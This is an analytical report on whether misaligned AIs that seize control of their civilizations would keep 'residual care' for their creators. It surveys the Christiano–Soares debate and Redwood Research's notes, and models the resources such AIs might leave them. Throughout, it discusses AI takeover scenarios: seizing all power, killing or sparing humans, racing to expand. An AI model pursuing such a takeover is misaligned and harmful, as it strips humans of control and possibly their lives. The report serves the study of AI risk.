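# If misaligned AIs keep a little care for their creators: what it changes about the values that spread across the cosmos

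## What is being supposed, and where does the idea come from?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what their makers intended. Much of the writing about it assumes that if alignment fails, a powerful AI with the wrong goals takes control and its makers get nothing. Some researchers think it quite likely that the AI would instead spend nearly all of its resources on its own goals and a very small part on the species that built it. We can call this small concern residual care. If it is common, and if many civilizations across the universe lose control to their AIs, it might change how much of the future's value survives and which values spread through space.

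### One case, and the terms it needs

Suppose a species in a distant galaxy builds an AI to run its factories and laboratories. The training goes wrong, and the AI comes to want as much as possible of a particular kind of crystal. It takes control of the planet and then the star system. Over the next few billion years, its probes reach a billion other galaxies and turn nearly all the matter there into crystal. But the AI also cares slightly about the creatures who made it, so it leaves them their planet and their sun.

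Assuming about 100 billion stars per galaxy, this AI holds 10²⁰ stars, so one sun is a 10⁻²⁰ share. A trillionth would be 100 million stars, and a millionth would be about a thousand galaxies (own arithmetic, on invented numbers). A tiny share can therefore be more than the makers ever hoped to own, even though the AI still uses everything else for crystal.

A misaligned successor is an AI that takes over a civilization's future and has goals very different from those its makers intended. The standard is what the makers intended, not what humans would want. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* likewise counts an AI as aligned if it shares the values of the distant species that built it, even if those values are very different from ours. An AI that wants to make crystal would therefore be an aligned successor if its makers had wanted crystal all along. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*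 (2025), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, adds that a misaligned AI must seize effectively all power to count as having taken over. This excludes an AI that bought its position from humans and largely kept its side of the deal.

An AI's creators are the evolved species that built it, which for an AI built on Earth means humans. Residual care is concern for the creators as an end in itself. Redwood Research distinguishes an AI that cares about humans because of its own preferences from one that keeps them alive because someone else, such as aliens it meets later, will give it something in return. The second AI may behave just as well, but it has no residual care.

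Longtermist value is the value of the whole long-run future, judged impartially, so that a good life in another galaxy a billion years from now counts as much as one here today. Longtermists usually treat value as roughly linear in resources, so putting twice as many galaxies to good use would produce about twice the value. By that measure the spared planet in the example adds very little, although it matters enormously to the people living on it.

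Universe-wide values also extend to regions that no agent on Earth can ever affect because light has a finite speed and space is expanding. Finnveden counts someone's values as extending to these regions if, supposing their choices could somehow make a large enough difference there, that difference would dominate their decision. This is true of someone who wants less suffering wherever it occurs, but not of someone who only wants her own town to do well.

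People ask about effects on places nobody can reach because of acausal trade, which is mutual benefit between agents who cannot interact, each acting on reasoning about what the other would do. Suppose the crystal-making AI infers that a civilization forever beyond its reach would like AIs to spare their creators, and would make some crystal in return if it concluded that such AIs do so. Each might do its part if it thinks the other's decision depends on the same reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld introduced a related proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in 2017. It says that an agent should benefit the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that agents who reason the same way will benefit its own values.

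### The 2023 exchange

The idea of residual care took its current, numerical form in an argument on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal writing on AI risk. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares gave three reasons why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them: the biosphere contains usable energy, Earth would freeze anyway once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light, and a species that has just built one superintelligence could build a rival. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave only a few lines to the objection that the AI might care about humans a tiny bit. He thought that making it care even that much was almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

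Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that the tiny bit was the crux. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, so even a very weak preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain. He also saw many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about "a civilization that created you". For scale, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources comes to about $100 a year.

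Soares and Christiano returned to the idea when Soares argued that an AI would not acquire cosmopolitan values merely by being intelligent. He meant a broad concern for other minds, including strange ones, which he said humans happen to have inherited. Christiano accepted this narrow claim but objected to what he heard as its undertone, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for atoms. He said humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and he found it striking that anyone could be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth.

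Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, in just the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But caring about weak agents' preferences could mean a great many things, and he expected most of them to leave the humans dead. During the exchange he became somewhat more open to the possibility that the AI would keep people around and warp them into something it likes better.

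Both men thought the loss would be enormous even if the AIs left humanity something. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%, and regarded handing over the universe as a grave decision even if nobody died. Soares said he had not thought much about whether humanity would get a spare asteroid, a place in an alien zoo or nothing, because the difference matters so little compared with the "cosmic endowment", all the matter and energy a civilization could eventually reach.

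The exchange was about humans and the AI they might build. Extending it to many civilizations is a further step, though Christiano's side of the argument lends itself to this, because any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it.

### What "care for the creators" can mean

Christiano's first reply describes an AI that cares about the civilization that made it, while his second describes one that cares about weak agents in general. If the crystal-making AI's probes reached a galaxy where an unrelated species had just learned to smelt iron, only the second disposition would lead the AI to care about that species.

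An AI with creator-specific care has no reason to spare the smelters, because it cares only about "the ones who made me". It might dismantle the smelters' planet while improving the weather on its makers' world.

General kindness, meaning concern for the preferences of whatever weaker agents exist, creators included, covers the smelters too. The creators may fare worse under it because they have no special claim. If an AI sets aside a trillionth of its resources for weak agents, meets a thousand species and divides the sum evenly, its creators get a thousandth of a trillionth (own arithmetic). Similarly, in Christiano's human example, cows get only a small fraction of what humans would spend on weaker creatures.

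People also speak of an AI that "keeps some of our values", which may not involve caring about anyone in particular. Its values may just partly overlap with ours. If the creators value happy minds and the AI happens to want some too, then part of what it builds is good by the creators' standards, even if none of them are still alive. In an extreme case, a species that wants as much computing hardware as possible loses control to an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. The AI builds hardware for its calculations, so the species gets most of what it wanted by accident. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* measures the overlap between two civilizations' values with a number, v. At v = 1, we care as much about a benefit to the other civilization's values as about an equal benefit to our own. At v = ½, we would be indifferent between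 a certain benefit to their values and a 50% chance of an equal benefit to ours.

Overlap is easy to mistake for residual care in the strict sense. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he would not count it as survival if the AI then built an optimized facsimile of them. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute, later made this one of their main replies. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that there are many ways an AI could come to have slightly human-like preferences, and that most of them do not give humanity a slightly nice future.

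Creator-specific care could save every living member of a species while preserving almost no longtermist value, and a large enough overlap in values could preserve much of that value without saving anyone.

### What the AI might give

The smallest gift is to leave the home planet habitable, or at least keep its inhabitants alive, and do nothing more for them. This would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the sunlight that falls on Earth at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, though he does not expect an AI to give up even that.

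A reader's comment on Redwood Research's notes shows how an AI could give humans this much and no more. In the comment's made-up utility function, the AI loses 1 unit for each human it kills. It values a star in human hands at 10 units and a star in its own hands at 1,000. Killing all eight billion people would therefore be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it will go to some trouble to avoid that. But it would lose 990 units for each star it gave to humans, so it never gives them one (the eight million and the 990 are calculated here from the comment's figures). Humans survive, perhaps happily, but receive only what is needed to keep them that way.

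A more generous AI might arrange its creators' welfare. It could cure their diseases, or house them in a simulation built for their pleasure. The outcome would depend heavily on whose idea of welfare the AI used. Soares imagined an AI that grants wishes, where only the most careful people wish for things that leave them alive and well. He asked whether such an AI would age a baby so that it had fuller preferences to satisfy. He also suspected that humans who met a fledgling alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it asked for. Christiano thought that this made ordinary decency sound rarer than it is. Someone who tries to help creatures and finds that they hate the help normally tries something else, and respect for others' preferences tends to bring some respect for their autonomy. Redwood Research's death count covers part of Soares's worry by treating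 everyone as dead if the AI rewires their brains to approve of it.

The third possibility is that the creators receive resources under their own control. The amount could range from an asteroid turned into a computer, which Soares mentions, to a star system, to the thousand galaxies that a millionth amounts to in the example. Finnveden writes of an AI giving humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia", which could be a gift of this kind or a generous case of arranged welfare, depending on who runs it. Control makes the creators an independent party again. They can pursue aims that their successor does not share, including universe-wide ones, and distant civilizations might have some reason to trade with them, whereas a species that the AI merely keeps alive and comfortable has little to offer in trade.

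The consequences of residual care therefore depend on which of these is meant. Longtermist value depends almost entirely on whether the creators control resources and how much they control. For an alien species that the AI meets later, the first question is whether the AI's care extends beyond its creators.

### The quantities to estimate

Whether misaligned AIs would care about their creators is disputed, and the definitions don't settle it. The question here is what follows if most misaligned successors have residual care. Someone who thinks that unlikely can give the answer less weight. The condition also leaves out spite. Christiano set spite aside too, though he allowed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want.

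Four quantities matter most.

- The care weight, w, is how much the creators' good counts in the AI's utility function. Christiano spoke loosely of how "kind" an agent is, and ran this together with how much the agent would spend.
- The resource share, s, is the fraction of its resources that the AI actually spends on its creators. It need not equal w. The AI in the reader's comment values a star in human hands at a hundredth of a star in its own, and the number of stars it gives away is zero.
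- How common the care is means the fraction of misaligned successors that have it. For questions about the universe as a whole, one would want to weight each AI by the resources it holds, since an AI with a billion galaxies matters more than one that never leaves its star.
- The scope of the care is who falls under it. It might cover only the creators alive at the takeover, or their descendants as well, or every weaker species the AI ever meets.

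## Why would such care be common across civilizations?

Let q be the fraction of misaligned successors that have residual care. We could learn a lot about q from a reason for such care that applies to any species training an AI, but little from one that applies only to humans.

An AI that could spare a species using few of its resources would still need a motive to do so. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion and will not send you $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune.

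### Christiano's case

Christiano's comparison of a millionth with a trillionth starts from humans, the only intelligent species we can observe. Anyone confident that AIs fall below a trillionth is predicting that they will be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he thought such a prediction needed strong support.

Christiano also had a general reason to expect small amounts of kindness. Human preferences are a jumble of loosely related desires, which differ from person to person and conflict within each person. The more separate desires a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. Selection does little to remove such a weak desire, because it puts the mind that has it at almost no disadvantage. Whether the desire appears therefore depends on quirks of how minds form, and he did not think anyone understood those well enough to be confident.

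Every species that builds a powerful AI faces the question of whether the AI will be kind to it, even if the species is not kind itself. So humans did not pick out kindness just because they happen to be kind. That would be the mistake of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agreed that it would be a mistake of this sort to predict that AIs will like art because humans do.

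He did not think the human example made kindness in AIs certain. He wrote that arguments about the peculiar origins of human kindness could bring the probability down to about 50% "or even somewhat lower", but not to roughly zero.

### The reply that human kindness was an accident

Soares had already set out his view of those origins in *niceness is unnatural* (2022). Our ancestors became kind because kind individuals had more children, presumably by forming alliances more easily. But a creature could also win allies by building a reputation for honesty, having a mind that others can easily read, or merging with a potential ally. Even a creature that does adopt some of its allies' goals must settle how many to adopt, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to punish. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these details differently, and to end up with something humans would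 not call niceness.

Empathy is his main example. Humans probably understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is a little painful. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation in an early essay collected on Read the Sequences, where he argued that the mirroring machinery already existed, so evolution needed only a small step to produce sympathy. An AI's mind is built differently from a human's, and it has to learn about humans from scratch, as something unlike itself.

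In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolved aliens might lack a general warmth towards others. A species that was good at arithmetic before it began living in large groups might have evolved exact instincts about kinship instead, favouring a relative who shares 50% of its ancestry over one who shares 12.5%. A species with family relations like those of ants might not need such warmth either. Kindness may also depend on accidents of culture. They argue that Christian universalism, the belief that all souls are equal before God, helped to end most slavery on Earth, and they doubt that every history would include something similar. They would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI is much less likely than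 an alien species to develop kindness by itself.

There is some disagreement about how much of an accident empathy is. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that it arises by default in brains like those of mammals. Such a brain has a few built-in rewards and punishments, such as pain, and must learn to predict which situations lead to them. An animal that has learned to expect pain when its own foot is crushed will also react somewhat when it sees another creature's foot crushed, because the two situations look alike. On this account, evolution often had to reduce empathy, for instance towards rivals. If the account is right, many alien species would have some empathy. It gives less reason to expect empathy in AIs, since a predictor with enough training learns to tell "my foot" from "your foot", and an AI may have no feet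 and nothing resembling pain.

Christiano's reply to the whole list of accidents matters a great deal for q. He said that each item is a separate way for kindness to arise, and that they seem to add up rather than depend on each other. Other species would lack some of ours and have others that we lack. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and each species has an even chance of having each one. If any single cause is enough for a trace of kindness, 99.9% of species will have it, but if all ten are needed, only one species in 1,024 will (own arithmetic, on invented numbers). Christiano's view is close to the first case and Soares's is closer to the second. The first seems more plausible for the very faint kindness at issue, though Soares has a stronger point about kindness in a form its recipients would want.

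### Caring in the wrong way

Soares called Christiano's trait "pseudokindness", because "kindness" suggested too much. He also suspected that humans would rather improve a weaker species than grant its wishes. If so, humans, the only example Christiano relied on, don't have the trait, and an AI with other tastes would improve weaker creatures differently.

The later argument, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, centres on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want". They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

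They also list ways an AI could read the preference literally and still ruin its creators' lives. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous. It might put everyone's mind into a simulation and then leave them alone, so that the first people to master the system rule it until the stars die out. In a note, they add that an AI that absorbed whatever humans talk about would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it towards ideas people like.

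These examples show that someone can care about others and still treat them badly. They don't show how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not predictions. Christiano replied that a helper usually stops when the other party hates the help, which would rule out several of the examples if the AI's care resembled ordinary human care. Soares answered that the harm might come through a series of steps that the creatures accept one at a time, ending in an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

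We should count an AI toward q only if its creators would prefer its form of care to death. An AI that keeps a rewritten version of its creators as a curiosity has a preference about them, but it has done them little good. q is therefore lower, perhaps much lower, than the fraction of AIs that care about their creators in some way.

### What other civilizations would share with us

A species that builds an AI nearly always wants the AI to do something for it, so during training the builders will usually reward behaviour that pleases them. This may be the most common cause of residual care, and it also directs that care towards the builders. Christiano pointed out that being kind to humans is a very good strategy for AIs in training, whereas evolution was not an attempt to make humans kind. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from Forethought, which studies the transition to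 advanced AI, describes today's AIs as "really nice and ethical".

Pleasant behaviour during training can have other causes, though. Evolution rewarded humans for finding energy-rich food and having children, and humans went on to invent ice cream and condoms. An AI rewarded for pleasing its makers might want some substitute for pleased makers. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against inferring that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and will leave its makers a respectable share of the future. Training to serve probably makes preferences about the creators common, but it is weaker evidence that those preferences are good for the creators.

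The next possible explanation is that AIs are trained on their creators' records. Modern language models begin by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about kindness. Another civilization might do the same, because its records would be a readily available source of knowledge about the world. But it might instead train its AIs on simulated problems, or have few records to use. The records would also carry the creators' attitudes, whatever they are. If a species is intensely loyal to its nest, an AI that imitates it may treat its own copies as its nest and its creators as outsiders.

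Kind creators therefore make a kind AI more likely, because they leave kinder records and reward kinder behaviour. If kindness is rare among evolved species, an AI that inherits its makers' attitudes will rarely be kind. Suppose 1% of species are kind to outsiders and half of their misaligned AIs inherit this. Inheritance would then contribute only half a percentage point to q, compared with 30 points if 60% of species were kind (own arithmetic, on invented numbers). Care that comes from training to serve depends less on the creators' kindness, because even a cruel species wants its AI to treat it well.

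The way humans became kind is much less likely to recur. Few species will have primate politics or a history that includes Christianity, and AIs will not model others as humans do, by imagining themselves in the other's place. So if residual care is common, it is probably because AI training produces it in many ways.

Some causes may also work against care everywhere. Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dim, when habitual kindness was useful because they could not work out whom to favour. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, and a smart enough AI can calculate when kindness is useful and drop it otherwise. Christiano found this the only compelling one of Yudkowsky's arguments, but replied that continued training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage during training, which it need not be.

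Reflection might also remove this care. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When the AI notices that it treats distant humans differently, it could fix the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by ceasing to care about the human in front of it. Any AI that revises its own goals would face similar choices. But an AI that cares a little when it begins revising has some reason to protect that care. Christiano doubted that humans who thought for long enough would discard 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures.

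### One civilization is a sample of one

Everything we know about minds that build AIs comes from Earth, which has not yet produced a misaligned successor. Suppose we began by treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and astronomers then saw one misaligned successor looking after its creators. Our best estimate of q would rise from 50% to 67%, but the range that contains q with 90% probability would still run from about 22% to 97% (own arithmetic, using Bayes' rule). Human kindness is weaker evidence about q than such a sighting would be, because humans are evolved creatures and q is about AIs.

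The probability that a misaligned AI on Earth would care about humans differs from q, the fraction of all misaligned AIs that care about their creators. Suppose someone puts that probability at 50%. They might think the outcome depends on local accidents, such as which company wins a race or what it happens to reward, so that about half of all civilizations get a caring AI. Or they might think that AI training works in much the same way everywhere and that nobody knows whether it produces care, in which case q is near 1 or near 0, with even odds. The two views give the same forecast for Earth but very different ones for the universe. If the second is right, we could learn nearly everything about the other AI successors by seeing just one of them, whereas we would learn very little that way if the first is right.

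Of the causes discussed above, training to serve and the effects of reflection could be similar in most civilizations, which would move q towards an extreme. But the creators' character and records would vary, which would move it back towards the middle.

### Which AIs end up with the resources

We are interested only in AIs that took control against their makers' intentions, and those may be worse than AIs in general. The same effect appears among people. Forethought notes that humans vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to seize power are more likely to have traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

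One reader of Redwood Research's notes reasoned this way and gave only about a 1% chance that a misaligned AI would spare humans because of preferences from its training. The reader argued that getting an AI to care about humans in a way that survives its becoming superintelligent would require a lot of successful alignment work, and that if this work had succeeded, the AI would probably not have taken over. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, said in reply to similar objections that a small preference of this sort is reasonably likely by default, even if developers make no serious effort at alignment beyond what is commercially useful.

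To illustrate this disagreement with numbers, suppose half of all powerful AIs have residual care. If these AIs are as likely to take over as the others, q is 50%. If they are half as likely, q is 33%, and if they are a tenth as likely, q is 9% (own arithmetic).

If an AI cares only enough to give its creators a trillionth of what it controls, that care is unlikely to stop it from taking over, since it can seize everything and still give them that share. An AI that cared a great deal might hold back. So AIs that take over would be much less likely than others to have faint care only if such care is a sign that alignment nearly succeeded, as the reader assumed. If ordinary commercial training leaves traces of care in almost every AI, the ones that take over will have them too. This second view seems somewhat better supported for care of any kind, and the view that care is a sign of near-success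 seems somewhat better supported for care in a form the creators would welcome.

Competition between AIs could lower q further. If several AIs on one planet are all building factories as fast as they can, they may outgrow any AI that devotes some of its resources to its creators. An AI that devotes nothing to them would then end up controlling the star system. Redwood Research lists this kind of industrial race, in which the AIs fail to coordinate, among the reasons that a small motive to keep humans alive might not be enough.

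The strength of the effect depends on when the AI gives up growth. An AI that always diverts a billionth of its growth would be only about five parts in a hundred million behind a rival by the time the rival had grown from one star to 10²⁰ stars. But Redwood Research expects most of the lost growth to come from a delay at the start, probably of less than a month. An AI that waits a month ends up half the size of an otherwise equal rival if industry doubles every month, but only about 6% smaller if it doubles every year (own arithmetic). A caring AI is therefore most at risk during the early race on its home planet. Later, when successors from different planets compete for the galaxies between them, a month's head start in a journey of millions of years makes almost no difference.

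Even without a race, care could disappear as AIs design new AIs. If each generation had a 1% chance of losing it, 37% of lineages would still have it after 100 generations and about one in 23,000 after 1,000 (own arithmetic). An AI that can check its successors' goals would avoid most of this loss. The AIs might also agree to share the burden of sparing their creators, so that none of them falls behind. Both depend on how early AIs become good at such checks and agreements.

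### How large could q be?

Redwood Research gives the highest relevant figure, about an 85% chance that a misaligned AI on Earth would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and 30% for a motive worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Both figures include AIs that spare humans because someone else would compensate them, so the chance of residual care can be no higher. Christiano's figure of about 50% or somewhat less addresses kindness more directly. Soares expected an AI to leave everyone dead, but was not sure the chance was above 90%. The reader's figure was 1%, and Yudkowsky's view, as Christiano summarized it, implies roughly zero.

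These are all guesses about Earth. If we apply them to other civilizations, q could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 80%, and values near the two ends deserve extra weight because civilizations may share the causes that matter most. The supposition that most misaligned successors have residual care requires q to be above 50%, towards the optimistic end of this range. It is most plausible if any one of several causes is enough to produce care, and if that care usually takes a form the creators can accept. Nobody has yet observed a misaligned successor, let alone measured q.

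## How does a little care turn into a share of resources?

A misaligned AI might care about its creators with a weight w of one in a million and still not give them a millionth of what it controls, which for the crystal-making AI came to about a thousand galaxies. A reader of Redwood Research's notes called it a fallacy to infer the share from the weight. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you don't spend 1% of your fruit money on apples. You just buy peaches. Even if you like some variety, you might buy only your five favourite fruits, which wouldn't include apples if they were your tenth.

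The reader thinks an AI that cares slightly about its creators would give them a small share of resources only if its other wants have some special feature, such as a taste for variety or diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, each extra galaxy of crystal matters less to the AI than the one before.

### Three ways to divide a universe

Let x be the fraction of resources that the AI uses for its own goal, so that 1 − x goes to its creators. The AI picks the x that maximizes its utility, which is (1 − w) times the value it gets from its own goal plus w times its creators' good. The split depends on how quickly each kind of value grows with resources. The calculations for the three cases are this report's own.

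Suppose first that both values are linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the value:

U = (1 − w)x + w(1 − x)

The AI loses 1 − w and gains w for each unit of resources it hands over, however much it has already handed over. Every transfer is therefore a net loss if w is below ½ and a net gain if w is above ½, so the creators get either nothing or everything. An AI with w = 0.49 gives them nothing, just like an AI with no care at all. The threshold would move if the AI thought its creators used resources better or worse than it did, but the outcome would still be all or nothing.

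This AI behaves like the peach buyer. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by his institute, MIRI. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn, even in a game it is sure to win. Someone could build a version that lets its opponent keep a pawn or two, but that version would not be simpler.

Now suppose that both values are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value:

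U = (1 − w) ln x + w ln(1 − x)

The next unit of resources is worth (1 − w)/x to the AI if spent on its own goal and w/(1 − x) if given to the creators. The AI stops handing over resources when these are equal, which happens when 1 − x = w. Here the creators' resource share s does equal the care weight w, so the creators of an AI with w = 10⁻⁶ get the thousand galaxies.

The remaining case combines a linear goal with care that saturates. The AI always wants more crystal, but it thinks its creators need only so much:

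U = (1 − w)x + w(1 − exp(−(1 − x)/k))

The number k sets the scale at which the creators have nearly all they need. With a share of k, they have 63% of the good that the AI thinks resources could do them, and with 5k they have over 99%. The AI hands over resources until the next unit does its creators only as much good, after weighting, as it would do the AI's own goal. This gives

s = k · ln(w / ((1 − w)k))

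as long as w/(1 − w) is greater than k. Otherwise the creators get nothing.

To set k, we compare one solar system with everything the AI could reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) puts the Sun's power output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and that of the "affectable universe", the region that someone setting out now could still influence, at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so one Sun is a 10⁻²⁰ share. With k = 10⁻²⁰ and w = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is about 32, so the creators receive about 32 solar systems, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the total. This share is about three trillion times smaller than w.

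| Care weight w | Share if both values are linear | Share if both are logarithmic | Share if the AI's goal is linear and its care saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²¹ | 0 | 10⁻²¹ | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 10⁻¹² | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

In the last column, an AI that puts nine times as much weight on its creators' good as on its own goal still gives them only 48 solar systems. By the AI's own idea of what is good for them, that already provides practically all of it, so more stars would add almost nothing.

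The choice of k matters much more than w. If we count stars instead of starlight, Ord gives between 10²¹ and 10²³ of them, so one star might be a 10⁻²² share. The creators would then get 37 solar systems instead of 32. But suppose the AI thinks its creators could make good use of a whole galaxy, one of about 20 billion within reach. With w = 10⁻⁶ they would get about ten galaxies, but with w = 10⁻¹¹ they would get nothing, because the AI would value keeping a galaxy more than it values satisfying them completely.

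### Which division would an AI make?

Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean that the AI would actually give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources for humans. He agreed that an AI could prefer humans to survive and still sacrifice them for one more galaxy, but he would not count that as enough caring.

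The two kinds of care have different effects when the AI's prospects change. Suppose it discovers that it can reach ten times as many galaxies as it thought. If its care is relative, it sets aside the same fraction as before, so its creators get ten times as much. If its care is absolute, it still values its creators at the same number of stars, which is now only a tenth as large a share of its resources.

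Another reader thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would care in the relative way. People often do because they are insensitive to scope, reacting to a large problem in much the same way as to an enormous one. The reader expected this habit to cripple many of a mind's abilities if the mind applied it everywhere. Greenblatt still found it plausible that a superintelligence's preferences would not be completely linear, or would not be only about how matter ends up. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. An AI with a similar reluctance to kill would give up whatever resources it took to leave its creators alive, but might give them nothing more.

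The logarithmic division also describes a mind that works like a committee. If a faction that cares about the creators has a millionth of the votes and controls a millionth of the budget, the creators get a millionth of the resources. The reader who raised the fruit example accepted that relative caring fits humans and minds made of bargaining parts, but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward.

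Christiano's picture of preferences as a jumble is compatible with the saturating case as well as the committee. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy. The AI can then satisfy its modest wants with few resources and devote the rest to the insatiable one. The shares would match the weights only if all of its important wants had roughly logarithmic diminishing returns. The saturating case requires only that one large want is insatiable and that the AI's idea of its creators' good can be fully satisfied with limited resources. It therefore seems the most likely of the three for an AI that cares at all, though nobody knows what form a superintelligence's preferences would take.

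The creators would do far better if the AI's own goal saturated but its care for them did not. Suppose the AI wants about one solar system's worth of crystal and its care is linear, again with w = 10⁻⁶. It would keep about 60 solar systems and give its creators the rest of the universe (own arithmetic), so s can also be vastly larger than w. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such a lazy AI, because a more driven one would make more money. A lazy AI might also build a machine that isn't lazy, if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted.

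### What does it cost to spare the creators?

The creators need very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so MIRI's essay puts the needs of everyone on Earth at 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even all of that sunlight is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the affectable universe (calculated here from Ord's figures).

An AI would lose far more resources to delay. If it expanded its industry as fast as it could, it might boil the oceans or take the planet apart. To keep its creators alive, it would have to slow down or move them into shelters first. Redwood Research expects this delay to last less than a month and estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

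Delay means fewer resources because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calculates that this limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion each year. He rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

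A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of the matter an AI could reach, or a quarter of a galaxy (own arithmetic). At a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but Ord finds that the fraction lost to delay is nearly the same at any speed above 2% of light speed.

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter dropped into a black hole could radiate 5.7%. An AI that could harness that energy would lose little by letting the stars burn.

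The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had earlier shown that this loss is huge in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives, if computers could simulate people. But he also concluded that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His reasoning implies that a month's delay loses less than one part in 12 billion of the future's potential value (own arithmetic). This limit is looser than Ord's figure, but it supports Greenblatt's estimate.

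Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. At Ord's rate, that is equivalent to a delay of between just under two days and five years (my arithmetic). Christiano's guess for the delay was closer to a month than a year.

The share of resources needed also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt thinks that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and leaving Earth's environment intact would take even more, though probably still under a billionth. An AI that cares only very slightly about its creators might therefore destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter.

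These losses would be similar for AIs from many other civilizations. For a given delay, the expansion of space puts about the same fraction of resources out of reach of any AI that sets out when the universe is as old as it is now, whatever its creators are like. The length of the delay could vary more, since some species would be harder to shelter than others.

An AI willing to give up a fixed amount of resources for humans might still let them die. The AI with the made-up utility function described earlier would give up at most eight million stars to avoid killing all humans, and the reader who invented it expected the AI to slow its industrial expansion for their sake. But if the AI can reach the whole affectable universe, and galaxies have 100 billion stars each, it loses eight million stars for every 14 minutes of delay (own arithmetic), so it would let everyone die rather than wait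 a month. Eight million stars is only about four parts in a million billion of what this AI could have.

### When a small motive is not enough

An AI may also be impatient. If it values crystal made next year 1% less than crystal made now, a month's delay would deprive it of almost a thousandth of everything it wants, about 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. With w = 10⁻⁶, it would wait less than an hour (own arithmetic). Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about the distant future it could win and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

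An AI could also fail to act on its care. Humans and their organizations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thought AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but found it plausible, though unlikely, that they would never act on their care. The reader who raised the fruit example described a related problem. If an AI's choices are partly random, slight caring might lead it to spare Earth when it has to choose only once, but a long plan would give it many chances to switch to something it prefers. An AI that kept to the plan with 90% probability at each of 100 steps would complete it about once in 38,000 attempts (own arithmetic, on invented numbers).

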